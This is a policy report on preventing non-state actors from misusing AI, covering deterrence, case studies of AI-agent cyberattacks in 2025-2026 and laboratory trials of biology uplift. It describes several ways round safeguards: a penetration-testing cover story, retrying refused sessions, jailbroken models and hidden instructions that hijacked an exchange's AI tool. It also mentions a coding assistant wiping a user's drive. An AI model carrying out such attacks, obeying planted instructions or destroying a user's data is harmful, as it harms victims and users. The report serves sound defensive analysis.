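# Preventing non-state actors from misusing powerful AI: national controls and cooperation between states

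## Why misuse by non-state actors is a different problem from state rivalry

Almost anyone can pay a monthly fee to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, plan laboratory work and answer technical questions. Most people use them for ordinary purposes, but some use them to steal or defraud, and governments fear that a terrorist group or a lone individual could use one to do damage that once required a state's resources. Each government can regulate the AI developers and users within its reach, but it depends on other governments to regulate the rest. That cooperation is politically difficult because the United States and China, which build most of the leading models, are rivals. Research on AI and war has dealt mostly with that rivalry. Misuse by non-state actors needs its own analysis because the threats that deter states work badly on many of them.

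### Terms

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, or a gang that locks a hospital's files and demands a ransom. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write emails in the style of the victim's employer. It does not include a coding assistant wiping its user's hard drive against the user's wishes, because nobody used the assistant to cause harm. Uplift is how much AI increases a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot gives some uplift if it works out why an attacker's program keeps crashing, but none if it only repeats what a search engine would have found.

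Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Users can reach a closed model, such as Claude from the American company Anthropic, only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor them, refuse their requests or cut them off. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run or alter them without the developer's knowledge. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. For example, developers train models to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes. They also filter answers and check customers' identities, but neither measure applies to someone running a downloaded copy.

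### Whom threats can deter

States restrain one another largely through deterrence, in which one side threatens to punish an act and the other decides that the act is not worth it. This works on an opponent that the threatening side can identify and that has something it does not want to lose. States usually meet both conditions, because there are only about two hundred of them, their cities and industries cannot move, and their leaders mostly want to stay in power.

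In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this logic to AI. They argue that each superpower could sabotage the other's most ambitious AI projects, by hacking or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centers, and that fear of this should keep both from trying to dominate. They treat terrorists separately because threats work by changing an opponent's intent, and they judge terrorists too unpredictable for that. States therefore have to limit what terrorists can do, by keeping advanced chips away from them, guarding powerful models against theft and putting safeguards on the models that the public uses.

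Deterrence between states can fail too. In *Against racing to AGI*, a critique of the idea that countries should rush to build human-level AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that a government might misjudge what its rival is training in a data center, fire missiles at the center and risk a nuclear war. But that failure would involve only a few parties, who know who the others are and where to find them.

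Non-state actors fail to meet the conditions for deterrence in different ways. They are harder to trace than states, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make tracing harder still, which may tempt attackers who count on staying anonymous. Many have no territory or economy to retaliate against. A few want to cause mass death, or are willing to die to cause it. Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, killed 13 people in Tokyo and injured more than 5,000.

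Ransomware gangs want money and would rather stay out of prison, so punishment would deter them if the police could find them and the country they live in would arrest them. Violent political groups often hold back as well. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) notes that groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because it loses them recruits, resources and legitimacy. Non-state actors whom no threat would deter are therefore probably a small minority, and the case for worrying about them has to rest on how many of them there are.

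### The argument from numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that case in general terms, without relying on AI, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He begins with the lucky fact that atomic bombs are hard to make. Each needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Nine states have the bomb today, and as far as anyone knows no non-state actor has ever had one. Bostrom then imagines that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Even then, no single person could easily destroy a civilization, since that would mean building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities. But there is some small chance that any randomly chosen person would want to destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity. If everyone had the means, hundreds of people would each destroy one.

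Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He says deterrence would be inadequate against them even if the police were certain to catch every one.

A more destructive weapon can threaten civilization even if it is harder to make. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, in a year, make a germ that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

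The number of actors able to cause a catastrophe matters much less in state rivalry than in misuse by non-state actors. If only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful having that ability would not be so alarming. The danger between states comes from situations that push ordinary leaders toward striking, such as the fear that the other side will strike first.

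A made-up example shows how quickly the chance of an attempted attack rises with the number of actors capable of one. Suppose each capable actor has a 0.1% chance of attempting a serious attack in a given year. The chance that one actor makes no attempt is 0.999, so the chance that none of *n* actors does is 0.999ⁿ, and the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Capable actors | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Average attempts per year |
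|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

The actors in the last row of this example are no more malicious than those in the first, but there are more of them. A government could reasonably hope to go decades without an attempt if there are ten capable actors, but it should expect about one a year if there are a thousand.

The calculation assumes that each actor decides independently. Real attackers copy each other, and Bostrom expects that a first attack of this kind would give people everywhere the idea. With copying, a thousand actors still average one attempt a year, but more years have none and the bad years have several. In the extreme case, all thousand respond to the same rare trigger, so the chance of any attempt in a given year is only 0.1%, but there are a thousand attempts when the trigger comes.

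The calculation also assumes that newcomers are as inclined to attack as those who already had the ability, but they might be less inclined. If ten actors each keep the 0.1% yearly chance of making an attempt and the other 990 each have a 0.01% chance, the yearly chance of at least one attempt falls from 63% to about 10%. Attempts can also fail. Kempkey and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the rate of attempts by the share that succeed and the severity of a success. If one attempt in twenty succeeded, a thousand actors at the original 0.1% would give about a 5% chance of a successful attack in a year.

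### Does AI add capable attackers?

Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in his sense, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is not. The answer matters a great deal because the remedy he considers for easily made weapons is policing intensive enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. In his sketch, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors around the clock. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

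The economist Robin Hanson objected to the premise in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series for guns, germs, planes or hacking that showed small groups becoming able to do more damage, though many people in technology say they are. He also warned against basing general policy on very unlikely, extreme cases, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law.

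That demand is fair, but later evidence only partly meets it. Kempkey and colleagues cite the nearest thing to a time series in the recent literature, a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels. There were 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. These counts show a military technique spreading quickly among criminals, but they don't show rising damage per attacker, and they reflect the spread of human skill and cheap hardware rather than AI.

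The argument for treating AI misuse by non-state actors as a separate problem rests mostly on how little money and skill it requires. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan notes that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that program better than all but the best humans. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors, adds that attackers can scale up such systems without building a bigger organization. Counterterrorism has long relied on watching materials, money and chains of command, and AI misuse leaves less of each to watch.

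Kempkey and colleagues explain that a chatbot, unlike a bomb-making manual, can answer a would-be attacker's follow-up questions and adapt its instructions to the materials at hand. A human mentor can do the same, but an informant or a wiretap could expose any conversation with the mentor. With a chatbot, the plotter need not tell another person. Still, decades of freely available manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks, because plotters also had to get materials, build the device and deliver it undetected. Several attackers and plotters used AI in their planning in 2025, but there is little evidence that it made their attacks more effective.

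AI will probably add attackers soonest in cybercrime, because the whole attack can happen on a computer. Criminals have used AI agents in real intrusions since 2025. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, reported a strong trend toward lower entry barriers for cybercriminals and fraudsters, who can buy AI-equipped toolkits as a service.

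*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk from each of nine kinds of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Human experts estimated how AI changes each factor for one scenario, and language models playing experts made such estimates at larger scale. By these estimates, the AI of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor drove the increase, and AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals. Some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new attackers, because the barrier to joining a ransomware group is not technical. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Even as a rough guide, though, their results suggest that counting attackers,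 as the table above does, captures only part of what AI changes, because AI also lets existing attackers try more often and do more damage.

Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* replies to Bostrom that experiences, especially of totalitarian rule and ideology, turn people into members of the "apocalyptic residual", those willing to cause mass destruction. Governments could therefore shrink the residual through deradicalization and by resisting totalitarianism. The paper offers this as an addition to Bostrom's framework, but Bostrom had already given a reason to expect little from it. He estimated that halving the residual might cut the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of willing users needed for catastrophe could lie anywhere across several powers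 of ten. Halving the residual changes its size by less than a third of one power of ten, which in most cases wouldn't affect whether it contains enough people to cause a catastrophe.

This holds for weapons that could end a civilization. Nearly all cybercrime and terrorism so far has consisted of attacks that each do limited damage. For such attacks, halving the number of attackers roughly halves the harm if each attacker makes as many attempts as before, so Ćirković's advice looks much better.

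### What rivals have in common

In military competition each side can gain from the other's weakness. Advocates of a race for advanced AI see it as a prisoner's dilemma, a view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out in a table of payoffs but reject, because racing endangers the winner too and cooperation has benefits of its own. In the advocates' version, each country gets 3 units of benefit if both hold back and 2 if both race. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final version, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each country and racing alone only 3. Each country then does best to hold back if the other does, but a country that holds back alone still gets nothing, so each has to trust the other.

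An attack by a third party, such as criminals or terrorists shutting down a power grid, harms the country attacked without giving either country an advantage of this kind. Chan therefore argues that the United States and China share an interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks that threaten their infrastructure, public safety or wider stability. He adds that their rivalry creates another danger. A group could attack one country and make the attack look as if it came from the other, and the two governments might escalate before anyone found out who was responsible.

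Zheng goes further, arguing that the two countries see much the same threats and can act on them without restraining their own AI development. They need only keep the most dangerous capabilities away from others, which should make the subject easier to discuss than military matters. Both writers were participants in a Track II dialogue, in which experts from the two countries talk without negotiating for their governments, and they also propose joint measures.

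The argument is right that neither government gains when a third party attacks it. But either might gain, or believe it gains, when a third party attacks the other, and a government that thinks so has less reason to help. Safeguards also cost developers money and lose them customers, while part of the benefit goes to the foreign country that would otherwise have been the target, so each side has some reason to let the other go first. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings essays, doubts that cooperation against non-state actors can succeed while the major powers use advanced technologies against one another. He also notes that laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes other weapons easier to monitor.

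### Where the two problems overlap

Qi Haotian, another of the Chinese participants, agrees with most of Chan's essay but objects that state and non-state domains are "not insulated from one another." Models, data, skilled people, cloud computing and open-source tools cross borders, and private companies and individual developers stand between the governments that regulate AI and the people who misuse it. Promises between governments are therefore not enough. Qi wants companies, research institutions and international organizations involved, somewhat as laboratories and health agencies share early warnings of disease. He also thinks the worst risks come from combinations, such as biological design tools with weak laboratory oversight and easy cross-border access to materials.

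Deterrence still fails against people who do not fear punishment. But the common interest in stopping them becomes harder to separate from the rivalry between states, because a measure against terrorists can also hurt a competitor. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues say that all nations have an interest in keeping advanced chips from terrorists, but they illustrate the smuggling that tighter export controls would catch with a hypothetical facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China. A Chinese official could, with some justification, read the same proposal as part of the contest between the two countries.

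States also arm non-state groups on purpose. Kempkey and colleagues note that Libya gave weapons to the Irish Republican Army and that Iran has spent four decades training, supplying and funding armed groups across the Middle East. They also cite reports that Ukraine sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, though this help seems to have played only a modest role. A state that sponsors a group doesn't want it disarmed, which weakens the claim that states have a common interest. However, a sponsor state has a known location, so other states can threaten it.

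Non-state groups' dependence on states has helped protect against nuclear terrorism. A 2024 report by the US National Academies, quoted by Kempkey and colleagues, concluded that a group would need a state to be complicit, to lose control of its nuclear safeguards or to collapse. Someone with a capable open-weight AI model on their own computer needs no sponsor for the work the model can do. They may still need one for skills that people learn in war zones and can't download, such as using a weapon under fire and getting past countermeasures. AI may also help sponsors by taking over some of the coordination and planning that made a network like Iran's so slow to build.

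Other governments shelter groups or fail to stop them. According to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, countries in conflict suffer about nine in ten of the world's terrorist attacks and 98% of the deaths, and the less able a government is to punish groups within its borders, the more terrorism comes from its territory. Threats can influence a government that chooses to tolerate a group, but they do little when the government has lost control of the area where the group lives. A government in that position needs money, training and police.

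Some states also behave like gangs. Hendrycks and colleagues class "small pariah states" with terrorist groups as rogue actors, and they mention the billions that North Korea has taken through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. They distinguish mainly between actors whom threats restrain and those whom threats do not, and they place a few governments in the second group. A lone attacker with a downloaded model is the hardest case, because only the government of the country where the attacker lives has direct power over them, and it may not know that they exist.

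## Criminal hackers using AI agents, 2025-2026

In the summer of 2025, a criminal broke into organizations in several countries and threatened to publish their data unless they paid. Claude Code, an AI agent that Anthropic sells to programmers, did much of the work. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run commands on a computer, look at the results and decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) reported at least 17 targets in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions and a defense contractor.

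The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with preferred methods and a cover story about testing security under contract. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, collected passwords inside the networks it entered, disguised its tools to get past antivirus software and copied out data. It then used the victims' financial records to estimate how much each might pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted figures from those records. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin.

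Anthropic concluded that a single operator can now do the work of a criminal team. The case is weaker evidence that AI turns amateurs into hackers, because this criminal already had methods to put in the file. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a second case that fits that claim better, in which someone sold ransomware kits on internet forums for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write the essential parts without Claude. Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the criminals used, and outsiders can't check them against the original conversations. Anthropic does not report whether any of the extortion victims paid.

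Anthropic has a team that investigates suspected misuse, but its report on the case doesn't explain how it detected the extortionist. It banned the accounts it found, began building a classifier (an automated screening tool) for this kind of activity, added another detection method and passed technical traces of the attack to partners and the authorities. It could do all this only because Claude is a closed model. But the ban came after the break-ins and did nothing to prevent the criminal from switching to another company's model.

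### The rise in autumn 2026

A year later, anyone could download a tool for such attacks. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed ones, and that underground markets were selling AI hacking services and models with their safeguards disabled. That summer, a free program called Artex appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which an organization has its own systems attacked to find weak points. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and Artex directs a language model of the user's choice to carry it out.

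Criminals and state hackers soon began using Artex. In an alert on November 13, the FBI said some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The FBI added that people with minimal technical expertise could use Artex to attack many targets at once. In one campaign, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms, according to Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the alert. Artex's developer denied responsibility for the crimes and removed the program from GitHub in October, but copies and a paid version stayed in circulation.

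Officials agree that attacks of this kind increased sharply, but they have published few numbers. On November 24 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government agency that helps organizations defend against hacking, announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It relied on incidents that organizations in several sectors had described to it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency was firm that the attackers used AI agents, and it named Artex and five similar tools. But a "marked rise" could mean a 50% increase or a tenfold one. The rise may also have taken time to become visible. When the NCSC launched its annual review on November 3, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the large number of newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming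 months, warns cyber chief*).

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the country's privacy law, received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 166 in April (*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, 2026). The daily rate in October was about five times September's. The published figures contain no information about AI.

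The 830 reports could come from far fewer separate attacks. If someone steals a company's personal data from a contractor, both the company and the contractor may report it. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes an intrusion at one Japanese vendor, Arcadia, that affected nearly 800 entities. At least 111 of those were municipalities, and the commission's table excludes reports from public bodies, but a similar intrusion at a vendor with mostly corporate customers could produce hundreds of reports by itself. However, the table also omits banks and telecoms companies, which report to other regulators, so it misses some attacks entirely. Companies must report within days of discovering a breach, but they may discover it long after the break-in. Some of October's reports may therefore concern older intrusions that companies found because the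 news had prompted them to look.

Other sources make the link to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. On November 5 Japan's National Cybersecurity Office warned businesses that attackers were highly likely to be using AI to study and break into their targets, according to 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026). Neither source estimates what share of the 830 involved AI.

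The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning dated December 5, uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. It says that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It is the firmest of the sources about the use of AI, but it gives no count. The FBI draws on its own investigations and victims' reports, and it lists signs that an attacker is using an agent. An agent makes decisions faster than a person, quickly rewrites failed requests and immediately tries any password it finds. Artex sometimes leaves its own name in a victim's records. However, an attacker can remove the name, and a skilled person with ordinary scripts can also work fast, so defenders will sometimes misclassify both agents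 and people.

| Source | What it measures | Number | Attribution to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, November 24 | Incidents that organizations described to it | None, only "a marked rise" since September | Firm, names the tools |
| Japan's privacy regulator, to October 16 | Companies' reports of breaches through unauthorized access | 830 in 16 days | None in the data, "highly likely" according to another agency |
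| FBI, December 5 | Campaigns known from reports and investigations | None | Firm, lists technical signs |

Not every disruption during the wave can be attributed to AI. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting Artex to the Microsoft 365 outage, nationwide halt to US flights and problems at large banks that came in mid-November, within days of the FBI's first alert about Artex. The figures also combine attacks by criminals and governments. A Japanese law professor whom Sim and Teo interviewed in October saw no evidence of direct state involvement in the Japanese breaches and thought the attackers wanted data to sell. But Microsoft attributed one attack that used Artex, on the software company ConnectWise, to hackers backed by the Chinese state. It is therefore unclear how much of the autumn's rise came from non-state actors, though money seems to have been the main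 motive in Japan and South Korea.

### Resold access and cheap models

The NCSC also reported that the attackers combined their tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." An API lets a program use a model on someone else's computers. The developer gives each customer a key, which works like a password and determines who pays. Illegal resellers obtain keys, for example by fraud or theft, and charge other people to use them.

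Resale defeats most safeguards that depend on knowing the customer. Suppose a developer checks the passport of everyone who opens an account. A reseller with a clean record passes the check, or steals an API key from a company that already passed it, and sells access to 50 criminals, who all appear to the developer as one customer. If the developer notices an attack and bans the account, all 50 lose access, but they can go to another reseller the same day. The developer doesn't have their names, so it can't blacklist them or report them to the police. If the key was stolen, the ban also cuts off the company that owned it.

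According to Greig, Amazon's security researchers observed groups with links to China using Artex to steal keys for AI models on a large scale. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys.

Safeguards that examine the request work better, because even a resold request passes through the developer's computers. A classifier like the one Anthropic began building in 2025 can screen a reseller's traffic as it screens anyone else's. However, honest penetration testers ask for many of the same things as criminals, and the 2025 extortionist claimed to be a penetration tester. A developer could answer such requests only for security firms whose identity it has verified. A key stolen from a verified firm would then be especially valuable, so the developer would also have to watch how these firms' keys are used and make stolen ones expire quickly.

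Neither kind of safeguard reaches users of open-weight models, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been released. In the attackers' Artex installations that analysts examined, the FBI found Chinese models most often, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed their popularity to their balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible resistance when the user described the job as penetration testing. Choosing the least restricted model to avoid stricter safeguards elsewhere is called safety arbitrage. Because these models are also cheap, it isn't clear how many attackers would have chosen them even if they had stricter safeguards.

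Weaker models can be enough for these attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui said many of the models are older and have safeguards that are "easy to overcome." If a model refuses, the attacker can open a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

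Bans and identity checks still have some value because they temporarily cut criminals off from the strongest models, add the reseller's fee to the cost of an attack and sometimes produce evidence. They work best when closed models are far better at hacking than any model an attacker can download, and Axios' reporting suggests that this lead was shrinking by mid-2026.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, The Record, 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism described in November, found that the thieves had prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's own AI tools. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori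 Segal argued that hijacking the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

If the FBI is right, a government was behind this theft, but it acted like a criminal gang. Only some remedies for misuse by non-state actors would work in such a case. Identity checks would have done little about the hijacked tool, because even if an outside developer supplied its model, a check on the customer would have identified Binance. Police cooperation would not help much either, because the thieves' own government would have to arrest them.

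Account controls can work against North Korean operatives who rely on a closed model, because a ban hurts a worker who needs the model all day far more than a thief who needs it once. In 2025 Anthropic found North Koreans using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies, to earn money for the regime in defiance of sanctions. Many could not write basic code or professional English without help. Anthropic discovered many of the accounts through public reporting and information from other companies, and it banned them.

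Other states can threaten North Korea more easily than they can threaten a gang, but further economic punishment may have little effect. The country is already under heavy sanctions, and its schemes to earn money abroad are partly a response to them. Military threats would be out of proportion to a theft and dangerous to make against a nuclear-armed state.

Protecting the target works whoever the attacker is, so a company doesn't need to know whether to expect a gang or a government. The FBI's December warning advises that an internal AI tool that reads untrusted material, such as emails or invoices, should need a person's approval to make payments or change records. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, and the tool may follow them. Whether this rule would have protected Binance depends on how the thieves took over its tool. Exchanges and governments can also trace and freeze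 stolen cryptocurrency, because any thief has to turn it into spendable money somewhere.

### Old weaknesses at a new scale

The NCSC's statement supports a skeptical view of AI-enabled hacking. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI agents also try one thing after another, which makes them easy to detect if defenders are watching. If this is right, a company that installs updates promptly, closes unused accounts and limits what each password opens has little to fear from most of these attacks. Governments might then do more good by helping organizations with these tasks than by trying to control models.

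Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, has compared the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also burns off the brush that feeds fires. Attacks, or the fear of them, may finally make organizations fix old problems, leaving them with safer systems.

Even a familiar attack does more harm when it takes almost no effort to try. In a made-up example, one organization in a hundred has left a known weakness open, and a skilled person needs two working days to check each organization. That person would spend an average of 200 working days per success. An attacker running ten agents at once, each needing three hours per organization, would average one success every 30 hours. Many organizations that were not worth a criminal's time now are, though the method and the weakness are the same. The NCSC made a related point when it warned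 that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes."

The harm also spreads beyond the organizations that neglected their security. Sim and Teo report that a ransomware attack on a Japanese cloud provider, IDC Frontier, disabled services for 495 corporate and municipal clients in October. One client, a frozen food distributor, had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners. None of those partners could have prevented this by updating their own software. The sources don't establish that the attackers used AI, but if AI makes such attacks more frequent, they will also harm people who had no control over the weakness.

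Installing security fixes also takes time and can cause damage. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a month. Every organization that uses the software has to test and install those fixes. Johnson notes that the rush to patch flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of that month's American outages. David Chismon, an NCSC official, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

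The skeptical view fits the attacks of autumn 2026, which mostly used cheap models. On December 1, a week after its statement about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability." KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had planted no flaw in the test network, so the models had to find their own way in. The test does not show that the models could break into a defended company, and criminals may not have been able to use them. But if models of that strength become cheap, attackers will be able to look for undiscovered flaws, which available updates will not fix.

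## Laboratory trials of whether AI helps novices do biology

Unlike a hacker, someone who wants to spread a disease has to grow and handle living material, which a chatbot cannot do for them. By 2025 the best models outscored experts on written biology tests, but those tests don't measure whether an untrained person could use the answers in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on that question.

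### The trial

The team recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. Half studied biology-related subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The team split them into two groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may already be more able or motivated. One group, of 76, could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the models' usefulness rather than the strength of their filters.

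Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff taught safety and stated the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

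Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main measure, the number of people who completed the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). That kept them from choosing a more striking measure afterward. Very few people in either group succeeded.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
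| Keeping cells alive, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Keeping cells alive, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | Ratio 1.42, 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

### What "no significant difference" means

A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The difference on the core tasks was far from meeting that threshold. But a trial can miss a real effect by chance, especially when only nine of its 153 participants succeed.

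The interval in the table's first row is wide. If the normal success rate without AI is 6.6%, the data are consistent with AI changing it to anything from below 2% to about 17%, and a government would respond very differently to those two extremes.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Far fewer participants did, so a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fair evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

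Several secondary results favored AI. The AI group finished the cell task about six days sooner on average. The team also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks put the chance that AI helps with a typical task at about 85%, with a best estimate of 1.4 times the success rate. These results deserve less weight than the main one, because the team added the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, and because some of many comparisons will fall below the 5% significance threshold by chance. Still, most of the results point in the same direction, and AI most likely gave modest help that was rarely enough for a novice to finish.

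The internet group had almost no experience, yet about one in fifteen completed the core tasks using only a search engine and some videos. Unlike an attacker, participants were given a laboratory and supplies, worked on a DNA task that the team had simplified, and did not have to join the steps into one continuous project or hide what they were doing.

### Why the result dates quickly

For most of the trial, which ended in August 2025, the strongest models available were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Some of the AI group's difficulties came from errors that newer models may make less often. The AI group ordered supplies for the DNA task sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones, because the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and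 colleagues note that specialized biology models released since the trial make far fewer such errors, and warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Test scores have also risen. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 22%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards. But the 2025 models also beat experts on such tests, and then gave novices little help in the laboratory. Higher scores are therefore a reason to repeat the laboratory trial, since they don't show on their own whether a model helps novices in practice.

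In a second controlled trial, Scale Labs, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley gave novices biosecurity problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. Novices with AI models consistently did better than those with only internet search, and they beat trained experts on several sets of problems. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials, dates both to February 2026 and calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to test the risk experimentally. The trials used different tasks, so the contrast between their results proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the idea that AI helps novices much more with planning than with physical work. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026.

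### Developers' thresholds

Most of the newer evidence comes from AI developers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for the most dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon.

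The participants in the Boston trial roughly matched the people described in CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities, but Anthropic did not necessarily measure large uplift. The company says of Mythos 5.1 that nobody can be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold, and it assumes that its recent models do. Similarly, in its May 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. Novices in the trial later used Opus 4, among other models, and gained modestly at most.

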